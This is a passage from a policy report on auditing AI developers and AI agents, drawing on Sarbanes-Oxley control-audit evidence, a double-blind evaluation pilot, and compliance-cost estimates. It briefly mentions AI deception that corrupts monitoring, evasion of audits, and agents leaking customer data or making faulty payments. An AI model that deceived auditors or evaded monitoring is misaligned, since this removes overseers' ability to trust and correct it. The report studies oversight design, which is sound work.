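| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, and any process or decision | Deception that involves several parties or corrupts the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion |

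They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. They estimated that one might be ready in early 2027 and the other in late 2027, if large investments started soon.

These levels show the limits of an audit more clearly than just saying that a company "passed". At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts what the developer says, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call this an audit. Even AAL-2 assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse when an important assumption stops being true, for example after a major change to the model. This suits AI better than a single year-end opinion, but it depends on someone noticing the change.

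An AVERI-style audit would help the payables company choose a model provider, but it would not cover the company's own prompt, tools and permissions. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a Singapore pilot that comes closer to covering these. The pilot, launched in February 2025, paired organisations already using AI applications with specialist testing firms.

### The double-blind pilot with Google

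Auditors need to keep some tests secret, because a developer that has seen the questions can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. But sending the questions to the developer's system normally reveals them, and developers rarely want to hand over the model instead.

On 27 August 2026, Google announced a pilot meant to solve this problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the evaluator could not see the model and Google could not see the questions. The partners were Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the testing consortium MLCommons, AVERI, and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

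The system used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts data in memory so that even the computer's operator cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the procedure in roughly these steps:

1. One side starts the enclave, which produces a signed hash of the software running inside it.
2. Both sides compare that hash with the software they expect.
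3. Google sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. Each side approves the code that will run.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the results to the agreed recipient and shuts down.

AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased MLCommons questions about hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had processed these questions before. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the Singapore institute then ran its own private set. An earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK's AISI in 2024 had used only public material, so neither side risked exposing confidential material.

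The pilot demonstrated a method, and Trask and colleagues published no safety scores. They acknowledge that the evaluators still had to trust Google in some respects. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it was too difficult to convert to open-source parts. Google also supplied the model and the cloud computers, and its own services signed and checked the report on what the enclave was running, which was part of the proof that the test was fair.

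The model was also small enough to fit on one Nvidia H100 chip, whereas the largest models would need many machines working together. The researchers found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. A signed hash identifies the software in the enclave, which may differ from the version customers later use, so an auditor relying on the result would need a further check that the two match.

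### Audit duties and proposals for AI developers

Current laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to publish information. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, classifies laws in California, New York and Illinois as transparency legislation. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside assessors, but it does not require them to hire any.

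The EU has gone further. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have independent outside evaluations unless they cannot find qualified evaluators, according to Brundage and colleagues. Signing is voluntary but makes it easier to show compliance with the EU AI Act. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed. Brundage and colleagues also estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluation of advanced AI, so a developer might truthfully claim that it could not find a qualified evaluator.

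The Decoder article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* summarises Amodei's June proposal for binding rules, under which qualified outsiders would test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated research. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that failed, much as US aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft.

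Dario Amodei published a further plan on 30 November, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted some of it, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) lists the main measures: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block training or releases. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days.

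The embedded evaluators matter most for record-keeping. An outsider who works at the company for months can see incidents as they occur and ask for the logs before anyone deletes them, whereas an auditor who arrives once a year depends on whatever the company has kept.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. He objected more specifically to an earlier bill. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The bill applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a fixed threshold that more companies will pass as computing gets cheaper.

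Sacks has a point about cost. A $1 million audit is a minor expense for Anthropic but could be a serious one for a start-up. This supports exempting smaller developers through a threshold that lawmakers update, much as Sarbanes-Oxley exempts smaller companies from the auditor's report on controls. It is a weaker reason not to audit the largest developers, including the one whose chief executive proposed the audits.

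A more practical problem is that much of the system such audits would need does not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a separate OpenAI proposal, which left measurement methods, thresholds and assessor institutions largely unspecified. Amodei's plan would draw on the same small group of evaluators. None of these laws or proposals would require the payables company to audit its own agent.

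### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment that measured the effect of this incentive in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to report their pollution, and they normally chose and paid the auditors themselves. The experiment compared this arrangement with an alternative over two years.

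In the treatment group, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated a random selection of the auditors' measurements. The researchers found that under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors in the treatment group reported more truthfully. Harvard Business School's *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* puts the difference in falsely favourable reports at 80%. The plants also improved their performance once they could no longer choose a lenient auditor.

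This is strong evidence that the usual arrangement can corrupt an audit, because the researchers assigned plants to the two systems at random and checked the reports against new measurements. It is weaker evidence for any single remedy, because random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat inspections were introduced together, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. Controls over an agent are also harder to check than a chimney's emissions, because an inspector can measure emissions again, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company's controls are effective.

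Sarbanes-Oxley includes only part of this approach. The company still pays its auditor, but the audit committee chooses the auditor instead of management. PCAOB inspectors review some of the audits, similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. Listed companies also pay a compulsory fee that funds the PCAOB, which is a precedent for paying reviewers from a common pool.

AI evaluators have fewer protections. They often depend on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model, which can discourage harsh findings even if the developer pays them nothing. The auditing institute AVERI accepts free use of models but no cash from leading developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that AVERI has also received a donation from a specialist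 AI insurer. An insurer wants an accurate view of the risks it covers but may care little about harm that its policies exclude.

Brundage and colleagues say that insurers, business customers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay instead, but that there is too little evidence to choose between these options. However, the independence rules they propose for their two highest levels would at least bar the audited company from paying. The repeat inspections may be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. A regulator could have a second team rerun a random selection of an evaluator's tests, if the developer has kept the same version of the model and the evaluator has kept the questions.

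## Whether audited internal controls work

The Gujarat researchers could measure the effect of an audit rule because they randomly assigned industrial plants to one of two systems. Congress, by contrast, applied Sarbanes-Oxley to almost every large listed company at once, so researchers have no similar companies outside the Act to compare them with.

Small companies that are exempt from the auditor's report on controls make a poor comparison group. They tend to be younger and more often lose money, and a finance department of four people can't divide duties the way a large one can. If these companies correct their accounts more often than large ones do, these differences may be the cause, rather than the lack of an audit of their controls.

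It is hard to isolate the effect of control audits by comparing the years before and after 2002. The stock exchanges changed their rules on company boards at about the same time, and Enron and WorldCom had made investors more suspicious of all companies' accounts. The Act also made several changes at once, so any improvement in reporting might have come from the control audits, the officers' certificates, the inspections of audit firms or the limits on selling consulting services to audit clients.

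### What the research on the Act concludes

Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 papers from accounting, finance and law. They concluded that financial reporting appeared to have improved after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but that there was only weak evidence that the Act caused the improvement. They found the research inconclusive on whether the Act's benefits exceeded its costs, and observed that the studies had done little to change researchers' prior beliefs, which ranged from strongly favourable to strongly hostile.

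In one study, auditors uncovered 6% of detected corporate frauds before the Act and 24% afterwards. Other studies found that managers did less to make profits look better through accounting estimates, although some seem to have switched to changing business decisions, such as cutting discretionary spending to reach a profit target.

The share of audited companies that received adverse opinions on their controls fell from 16.9% in 2005 to 2.4% in 2010. Companies may have repaired their controls, but the PCAOB also relaxed its standard for these audits in 2007, so auditors may have found fewer weaknesses partly because they tested less.

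The evidence on Section 404 is better than the evidence on the Act as a whole, because regulators phased the section in. Iliev (2010), which Coates and Srinivasan single out for its design, compared companies just above and just below a value of $75 million. In 2004 only those above the line had to comply, and a company worth $76 million should otherwise be much like one worth $74 million. The companies above the line reported more cautiously, with lower accruals (amounts recorded before or after the cash moves, which leave managers some room for judgement). Small companies' shares rose when regulators postponed the requirement, so investors apparently thought this improvement cost too much.

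Studies of two other groups found improvements. After a 1992 rule made US banks report on their internal controls, the sums they set aside for bad loans predicted their later write-offs more accurately. After Section 404 began to apply to European companies listed in the US, analysts' forecasts for those companies became more accurate relative to forecasts for similar companies without a US listing. Coates and Srinivasan think these studies support the view that Section 404 improved accounting, at least in the groups studied. None of the groups represents the large American companies at which Congress mainly aimed the Act.

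Researchers have also tried to measure costs and benefits together by looking at share prices on days when the Act became more or less likely to pass. One study found that prices fell on those days, and three found that they rose. Other news, including about the Iraq war, came out on some of the same days. Investors also couldn't have known in 2002 that regulators would later soften Section 404 and exempt small companies from part of it.

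Coates was more favourable when he testified to Congress in June 2025. He said there was "no serious debate" that the PCAOB had improved the auditing of public companies. He cited a 2005 survey in which 83% of finance chiefs at large companies agreed that the Act had increased investor confidence. Only 33% agreed that it had reduced fraud, which bears more directly on whether the controls work.

Coates also pointed to restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. They rose after the Act and then fell, and he attributes the rise to better audits and the fall to better controls. Both explanations may be right, but if a rise and a fall both count in the Act's favour, the number of restatements is a weak test of the Act.

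Coates's evidence on the cost of raising money is more persuasive. In a 2009 study, the return that investors demanded from a company changed by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points after an auditor confirmed that its controls had improved or worsened. Investors seem to find these reports informative. The study is weaker evidence that better controls caused the whole change, because companies that repair their controls often replace managers and hire a better-qualified finance chief at the same time. Even in 2025, Coates left open whether the Act's overall benefits exceeded its costs.

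### Do control opinions warn of trouble?

The auditor's opinion on controls sometimes warns investors before a company's accounts turn out to be wrong. GAO cites a 2023 study by Radu and Zanella of 106 companies that were large enough to need the opinion, half of which restated their accounts between 2005 and 2018. Among those that restated, 34% had received an adverse opinion while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66% had received a clean opinion, which the auditor revised after the problem became public.

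The percentages correspond to these numbers of companies:

| Auditor's opinion on controls | Accounts later restated | Accounts reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse | 18 | 3 |
| Clean | 35 | 50 |

Adverse opinions were six times as common among the companies that restated, so they are informative. Radu and Zanella call the auditors "somewhat effective", which seems fair. But the sample is small, and half of its companies restated, a far higher share than among companies in general.

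Suppose that 30 of 1,000 companies are going to restate. At the rates in the table, about 10 of the 30 would receive an adverse opinion beforehand, and so would about 55 of the other 970. Only 10 of the 65 adverse opinions, about 15%, would come before a restatement, so an investor who treated every adverse opinion as a forecast would usually be wrong. A clean opinion would reduce the estimated chance of a restatement from 3% to about 2%. An adverse opinion that isn't followed by a restatement isn't necessarily a mistake, since the auditor reports only a reasonable possibility of an undetected error and the company may fix the weakness in time.

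GAO describes a 2017 study of 127 fraud cases that came to light through lawsuits and enforcement actions between 2005 and 2010. In 36 of them (28%), an auditor had already reported a material weakness. That is well above the share of all companies that received adverse opinions on their controls in those years, and the study found that a reported weakness predicted the discovery of fraud within three years. In the other 91 cases, investors had no such warning. Some of those companies may have had sound controls that senior managers overrode. In a 2024 survey of fraud examiners, override was the main contributor in 19% of frauds and a lack of controls in 32%.

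GAO's own work produced a much higher figure. In a random sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023, GAO found that management had cited ineffective controls in 93. Most of these statements came after the company had found the error. Managers who have announced that their published accounts were wrong would find it hard to claim that their controls worked, so the figure does not show that control reports predict 93% of failures.

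To test whether control reports predict restatements, a researcher has to start with the reports and follow the companies forward. GAO cites a study of restatements from 2013 to 2022 by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms. The study found that reports of ineffective controls did not predict restatements. It also looked back from material restatements and found that 97% of control reports issued within a year of one disclosed a weakness.

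The 2008 financial crisis was a harsher test. The investment bank Bear Stearns received a clean report from its auditor on 28 January 2008 and failed on 14 March. The mortgage lender Thornburg received one on 27 February, and its auditor withdrew it six days later. Coates and Srinivasan say these failures called the banks' earlier accounting into question, although a collapse doesn't prove that the opinion on controls was wrong, because a bank can describe its loans accurately and still fail. They also cite a large study in which short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, could identify the weak banks beforehand, but auditors showed no ability to do so. However, small and medium-sized banks whose auditors specialised in banking were less likely to fail.

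### Does the outside audit add anything?

Companies exempt from the auditor's report still assess their own controls, so comparing them with companies that also need the report should show what the outside auditor contributes. Two studies that make this comparison reach opposite conclusions.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, studied companies below the $75 million threshold from 2007 to 2014. They estimated that the exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees. They then tracked the later profits and share prices of companies that had probably reported ineffective controls as effective. These companies lost an estimated $719 million in operating performance because they had not repaired their controls. Investors also learned of the problems late, which delayed a $935 million fall in market value.

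*Section 404(b) Auditor Attestation Real Costs* (Free Writings & Perspectives, 2018) used a sample that included 5,302 exempt firms. It estimated that 9.3% of those reporting effective controls actually had ineffective ones, and that an outside audit would have reduced this to 5.8%. More than half of the misreporting would have continued with an audit.

Adding the $719 million in lower profits to the $935 million fall in market value could count some losses twice, because lower profits are one reason market value falls. A delayed fall also moves money between investors, since those who sell before the bad news gain at the buyers' expense. The $719 million alone is almost twice the fees saved, but this comparison assumes that weak controls caused the lower profits. A troubled company may have weak controls and falling profits for the same underlying reason, which an auditor's report wouldn't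 fix.

Shareholders of every exempt company shared the savings, while the losses fell on shareholders of the companies that misreported. A typical exempt company could therefore gain from the exemption even if exempt companies as a group lost money from it.

The low-revenue exemption of 2020 allowed a different test. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, revised in 2024 to cover the results) compared changes at companies below the new $100 million revenue line with changes at companies just above it. Under this design, called difference-in-differences, an event such as the pandemic would not distort the comparison if it affected both groups equally.

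McCallen and colleagues found no evidence of harm. Companies below the line did not report more material weaknesses than those above it, or have more misstatements or unusual accruals. Few of them chose to pay for the audit once it was voluntary, and the researchers infer that most companies don't think it is worth the money.

The SEC estimates that fewer than 6% of exempt companies bought the audit voluntarily in 2024. It cautions that managers deciding whether to buy one may not consider the benefits to people outside the company, such as greater confidence in the market. Regardless of cost, some managers may also refuse because they don't want an outsider to examine their controls.

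### Restatement rates by type of company

If the outside audit makes accounts more reliable, audited companies should have to correct them less often. GAO reproduces SEC figures on the share of companies in each group that made a material restatement, by the year of the faulty accounts.

| Type of company | Auditor's report on controls | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | Exempt | 3.3% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
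| Medium-sized | Required | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Large | Required | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Recently listed | Exempt | 4.9% | 4.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

The audit requirement explains little of this pattern. Very small companies without the audit restated about as often as medium-sized companies with it. Recently listed companies, which are generally young, restated most often, and the largest companies restated least often.

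The similar rates in the first two rows don't prove that the audit does nothing. The very small companies might have been expected to make more errors, so their similar rate could also mean that some of their errors remain undiscovered. An auditor who tests controls may find mistakes that would otherwise have stayed in the accounts, and each one adds to the audited group's restatement count. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) reports that SEC officials raised this possibility with GAO's staff.

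That earlier report covers 2005 to 2011 and finds that exempt companies restated slightly more often. On average they made up 60% of all companies and 64% of those that restated, so their restatement rate was nearly a fifth higher than that of other companies. A 2009 industry study found a wider gap among companies that said their controls were effective. They restated 46% more often if no auditor had checked that claim. This is the most relevant of the simple comparisons because it concerns how far investors can believe what management says, but it does not adjust for company size.

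Restatement totals can also mislead for reasons unrelated to controls. Exempt companies made up about half of all companies in 2021 but accounted for 77% of restatements. Sixty percent of those came from special purpose acquisition companies, which exist only to buy or merge with another company. These companies had boomed, and many restated their accounts twice because of how they had recorded certain shares and warrants (rights to buy shares later).

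### Can both exemption studies be right?

The two studies looked at different companies. Ge and colleagues covered the smallest listed companies, some of which may never have had an auditor test their controls. The companies exempted from the audit requirement in 2020 had higher market values but very little revenue, and most had recently been audited. *SEC's Carve-Out from SOX 404(b) for Low-Revenue Companies* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) quotes the SEC's reasoning that such companies may be less prone to restatements over when to record revenue. For example, a biotechnology firm with no product to sell could have poor controls over sales for years without misstating its sales.

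The two studies also measured different things. Ge and colleagues looked for weaknesses that companies had failed to disclose, while one of McCallen and colleagues' main measures is the number that companies disclosed. If a company loses its auditor's report and stops noticing its own weaknesses, that number won't rise and may fall. McCallen and colleagues' figures on misstatements and accruals should eventually reveal such a company, but only after somebody finds an error or the accounts start to look unusual.

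The SEC expects any effect of an exemption on company controls to be gradual, because newly exempt companies start with controls that an auditor recently tested.

Restatements are also so rare that a study could miss a real effect. If losing the audit raised the yearly rate of material restatements by a third, from 2.7% to 3.6%, a simple comparison would need about 5,900 yearly observations on each side of the revenue line to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The SEC's figures imply only about 6,000 reporting companies of all kinds. Accruals are more useful because every company has them every year, but they are a less direct sign of error.

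These differences explain a lot, but not everything. McCallen and her co-authors had earlier studied companies on either side of the $75 million line from 2004 to 2015, and their study overlaps heavily with Ge and colleagues' subject. In a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they report finding no improvement in restatements or accruals from the outside audit. Exempt companies were more likely to disclose weaknesses, and those weaknesses predicted later restatements just as well as the ones audited companies disclosed.

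These findings are compatible with Ge and colleagues' result. Exempt companies could have more weaknesses in total, disclose many of them honestly and conceal or overlook others. The earlier study tested whether the disclosures were informative, but didn't measure how many companies failed to make one when they should have. Still, the absence of any improvement in restatements counts against the view that the audit makes small companies' accounts much more reliable. Iliev did find more cautious accounts at the same threshold in 2004, so the effect may have been strongest when companies first had to put their controls in order.

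The evidence is therefore stronger for having companies assess and disclose their controls than for making every small company pay an outside auditor to check the assessment. For large companies, the question is still open, because almost none have been exempt since 2004. The SEC's May 2026 proposal would exempt about 60% of the companies that now need the audit, and most of these are larger than the companies in either study. The SEC argues that larger companies have stronger controls and more analysts watching them, but concedes that the controls may be stronger partly because auditors have been testing them.

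### Why researchers can count the failures

All of these studies depend on the uniformity of financial reporting. Every listed company produces accounts for a fixed period, and common accounting rules determine what those accounts should contain. Researchers can therefore say what counts as an error and whether it was material.

Failures also become public, because a US company that decides investors can no longer rely on its published accounts must announce this within days. Commercial databases collect the corrections, so GAO could count 6,436 restatements by 4,536 companies between 2005 and 2011. Because the number of listed companies is also known, researchers can calculate restatement rates and compare them between groups of companies.

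Even so, restatements reveal only the errors that somebody has found. Arthur Andersen's collapse gave researchers a rare chance to estimate how much goes undetected, because the firm's clients had to hire new auditors who had no reason to protect old mistakes. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2013), as Coates and Srinivasan report, assumed that these auditors would expose frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and on that basis estimated that about 15% of public companies were committing fraud in any given year. The figure is uncertain, but if it is even roughly right, most corporate fraud never appears in the data used to judge the Act.

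Companies publish nothing comparable about their AI agents. The $48,000 payment was discovered because a supplier wanted its money, but a customer might never learn that an agent had emailed their details to a stranger. Nobody can compare failure rates between companies that have outside auditors test their agents and companies that don't until someone defines a failed run and requires companies to report it.

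## What compliance costs

The closest guide to the cost of requiring companies to test their AI agents and report failures is what companies spend on complying with Sarbanes-Oxley. Nobody knows that figure precisely, even after more than twenty years.

### What companies pay for

GAO divides the cost of complying with Section 404 into staff and consultants, technology, travel between offices, and the outside auditor's fee. Its analysis of a 2013 survey suggests that this fee made up almost half the total at companies that needed the auditor's report.

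Compliance costs are hard to separate from ordinary spending. The accounting system that blocks an oversized payment also pays the suppliers, so the company would have bought it anyway. The auditor usually sends one bill for auditing both the accounts and the controls. A manager who dislikes the Act could count the whole price of a new accounting system as a compliance cost, and another manager could count none of it.

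GAO worked around this by looking at companies that lost their exemption from the auditor's report between 2019 and 2023. In a sample of 98, the median audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the first year the requirement applied. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies ask for the extra work early, so the $219,000 probably misses some of the cost. But companies usually lose the exemption because they have grown, and growing companies pay more for audits anyway. A second analysis of 96 companies adjusted for revenue and found costs 19% higher at companies that needed the report. GAO warns that neither sample supports conclusions about listed companies in general.

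Audit fees also don't include the cost of the company's own work. GAO cites average internal costs from a 2023 survey of more than 500 respondents by the consulting firm Protiviti.

| Type of company | Average internal cost per year |
|---|---|
| One location | About $700,000 |
| Ten or more locations | About $1.6 million |
| Revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion | $1 million to $1.3 million |
| Revenue above $10 billion | About $1.8 million |

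These sums are several times the $219,000 rise in audit fees, but they include the cost of management's own assessment, which even exempt companies must carry out. The survey's respondents are also not a representative sample.

Other estimates vary mainly because they include different costs. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) cites a 2017 study that put the extra audit fee at about $100,000 a year. It also cites a 2009 survey figure of $759,000 for the first year, including consultants and staff time.

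Individual companies can report much larger effects. *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens* (Ho, 2025) quotes the chief executive of Arcutis, which develops drugs for skin diseases. He told Congress that the company had spent $11 million on Section 404(b), that the requirement had roughly doubled its auditor's fees, and that outside help cost another half a million dollars a year. He was arguing against the requirement, and a doubling is far above GAO's median of 13%. But the median doesn't show how much the worst-affected companies spend, and a company with few sales has little income to pay such bills.

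### Why small companies pay relatively more

Much of the work takes about as long at a small company as at a large one. Writing down how staff approve a new supplier takes no longer for 20,000 suppliers than for 200, and an auditor may test a few dozen approvals in either case. Large companies can also afford better control systems, which can reduce the testing an auditor has to do.

*Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* (Gates and Leuschner, 2007) reproduces median audit fees as a share of revenue for 2004, the first year of the requirement. Four of its six size groups appear here.

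| Market value | Companies not filing a control report | Companies filing one |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $75 million | 0.79% | 1.14% |
| $75 million to $250 million | 0.35% | 0.56% |
| $500 million to $700 million | 0.20% | 0.30% |
| Above $1 billion | 0.07% | 0.13% |

The gap between the two columns is 0.35 percentage points for the smallest companies, or $70,000 on revenue of $20 million. For the largest it is 0.06 points, or $3 million on revenue of $5 billion. So the cost rises with size, but much more slowly than revenue. The smallest companies were already paying the highest share in 2003, before the requirement began. Companies that filed reports may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their fees.

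Iliev's 2010 study partly addresses that problem by comparing similar companies on either side of the $75 million line. Companies above the line reported more cautiously, their audit costs rose substantially, and their share returns were lower than those of companies that could wait to comply. His results come from the Act's first years, when the work was new and the audit standard was more demanding, so they probably overstate what the same company would pay now.

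Some companies apparently kept their public float just under $75 million to avoid the requirement. The SEC cites a study that found this pattern between 2003 and 2009 but almost no sign of it from 2010 to 2015. Managers who hold down their company's float to avoid the rule must think it expensive. This also makes comparisons between companies on either side of the threshold less reliable, because those just below it may include the ones most anxious to avoid an audit.

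Ivy Zhang's 2007 study used postponements instead. Among very small companies, those given a longer delay gained 1.3% more in market value than those given a shorter one. For the median company, worth $22 million, that is about $286,000. Among larger companies, with a median value of $509 million, the difference was not statistically significant.

### How the 2007 standard changed the bill

In 2007 the PCAOB replaced its original standard for control audits, partly to remove procedures it considered unnecessary. The new standard let auditors concentrate on the controls most likely to let a material error through. GAO reported in 2013 that compliance costs had fallen since 2004 for companies of all sizes.

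It is harder to tell how much of the fall came from the new standard. One study found that audit fees rose by more than 50% when companies first became subject to the requirement between 2004 and 2007, compared with about 8% at companies already subject to it. GAO later found a 13% rise for the same change in status. But by then auditors had years of practice, and new companies could copy procedures others had worked out. Corporate insiders surveyed in 2008 and 2009 also reported that costs fell steadily with experience.

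The way inspectors apply a standard may affect costs as much as its wording does. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the auditor spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The committee member blamed the PCAOB's demands, since the company had not grown in proportion. PCAOB officials replied that neither the standard nor their approach to inspections had changed. In Protiviti's surveys, internal costs stayed roughly flat from 2016 to 2023, partly because companies moved work to cheaper countries.

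New technology can raise compliance costs before it lowers them. Companies have bought AI and other software to automate their controls, and auditors have to test each new system in its first year. A payables agent would also need this testing, and if its provider replaces the model every few months, auditors could have to repeat the first-year work every year.

### The SEC's 2026 proposal

On 19 May 2026, the SEC proposed to require the auditor's report only from companies with a public float of at least $2 billion. The requirement would apply only once a company had met that threshold for two consecutive years and had been a reporting company for five years. The SEC estimates that 1,596 companies, or 26.7% of reporting companies, would become exempt. This figure includes some banks that would still need an auditor's report under separate banking rules. The payables company, with $40 million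 in yearly profit before tax, would probably be exempt.

The SEC argues that lower costs would leave companies with more money to invest and encourage more of them to list their shares. Companies above the new threshold account for about 93.5% of the market's public float, so most of investors' money would stay in companies with audited controls. Auditors of exempt companies would still have to understand the controls when auditing the accounts, and report any serious weakness they happened to find to management and the audit committee.

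The SEC expects each newly exempt company to save 375 staff hours and $202,500 in outside fees a year. With staff time valued at the SEC's blended rate of $616 an hour, the total is $433,500 per company, or about $690 million a year for all 1,596 companies. The per-company estimate is weak because the SEC took the hours and fees from its own 2020 rule, which covered smaller companies, and raised the fees by half for inflation. Larger companies may save more.

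Audit firms would lose much of this money. Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, cites a Financial Times report that firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees. That is about $250,000 per newly exempt company, close to GAO's median.

The SEC estimates that the whole proposal would save about $1.9 billion a year, including savings from shorter reports, and puts the costs at $73,920. The cost figure covers only the time some companies would spend on one new disclosure. The SEC acknowledges that weaker controls could make accounts less reliable and capital more expensive, but it puts no dollar value on either effect. The two totals therefore don't show that the benefits exceed the costs.

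Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but opposes the proposal as written. He particularly objects to the five-year rule because it would exempt some very large companies. GE Vernova, an energy business that separated from General Electric, has a public float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees. It already pays for an audit of its controls, but would no longer need one until it had been reporting separately for five years. Reddit, with a float of $21 billion, would also be exempt. Georgiev wants companies now in the top category to stay there, and he wants a much shorter wait for large businesses that separate from listed parents.

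He also rejects the 93.5% figure as a measure of protection, because using it that way assumes that investors own the whole market. Someone with savings in one exempt company gets no benefit from audited controls at another. He adds that Congress may not have given the SEC power to exempt most listed companies by changing a definition. Courts sometimes require clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision this important.

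It is also doubtful that cheaper compliance would bring more companies to the market. The SEC itself cites a 2024 study which found that regulatory costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies. Other research points to takeovers, easier private funding and the poor profits of small businesses. If those are the main causes, companies would still save money, but investors would lose audits and gain few new companies to invest in.

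In *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*, Perry, Walsh and colleagues (2026) point out that the two-year test could place companies of similar value under different rules, depending on what they were worth the year before. They also ask whether some companies would keep the audit to satisfy investors. Gibson Dunn adds that existing contracts might require a company to keep it.

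The proposal was still pending in late November 2026. The latest entry in the SEC's *Comments on Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations* (2026) records a meeting on 9 November, and the file contains no final rule. If the rule takes effect in 2027, a qualifying company could start using the exemption in its next report that year.

The SEC has asked the public whether companies' growing reliance on IT systems makes audited controls more relevant. It probably does for a company that lets agents pay its suppliers, because a single faulty setting can affect thousands of payments before anyone looks at them.

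### Storing an agent fleet's logs

Nobody has yet run a Sarbanes-Oxley regime for agents, so any estimate of its cost depends on assumptions. In the estimate below, only the hourly rates for auditors ($348) and lawyers ($744) come from the SEC's proposal. The other inputs are invented, and a company could replace them with its own.

Suppose the payables company now runs agents in several departments that together take 100,000 actions a day. Each action is one tool call, and its record is 100 kilobytes, enough for about 16,000 words of instructions, results and reasoning. The company keeps every record for seven years, ignoring any privacy rule that would require it to delete some sooner. Cloud storage costs $0.025 per gigabyte per month, close to the large providers' list prices in recent years.

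100,000 actions × 100 kilobytes = 10 gigabytes a day

10 gigabytes × 365 days × 7 years = 25,550 gigabytes

25,550 gigabytes × $0.025 × 12 months = $7,665 a year

The company reaches that yearly cost only after seven years, when the archive is full. A second copy in another location would double it to $15,330. If the company kept only compact 512-byte records, the size that Agent Flight Recorder used, one copy would cost about $39 a year, but the records would lack many of the details needed to replay a run.

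### Storage compared with reading and testing

The next table adds the cost of using those records, based on the following assumptions. An AI model reads every action, using 25,000 tokens per action at $0.10 per million tokens. Staff costing $75 an hour spend three minutes on one action in every 1,000, including any that the model flagged. Auditors spend 400 hours a year testing controls and another 40 hours after each of four model updates.

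The legal cost is based on one dispute a year. In the $48,000 case, the supplier's lawyer might ask for the records of all 600 bank-detail changes that year, to show that the agents checked none of them properly. Each change has 20 entries, so the company's lawyers would have to read 12,000 entries, at one minute each, before handing them over.

| Yearly cost | 1,000 actions a day | 100,000 actions a day |
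|---|---|---|
| Storage, two copies | $153 | $15,330 |
| AI model reading every action | $913 | $91,250 |
| Staff review | $1,369 | $136,875 |
| Control testing | $194,880 | $194,880 |
| Legal review, one dispute | $148,800 | $148,800 |
| Total | $346,115 | $587,135 |

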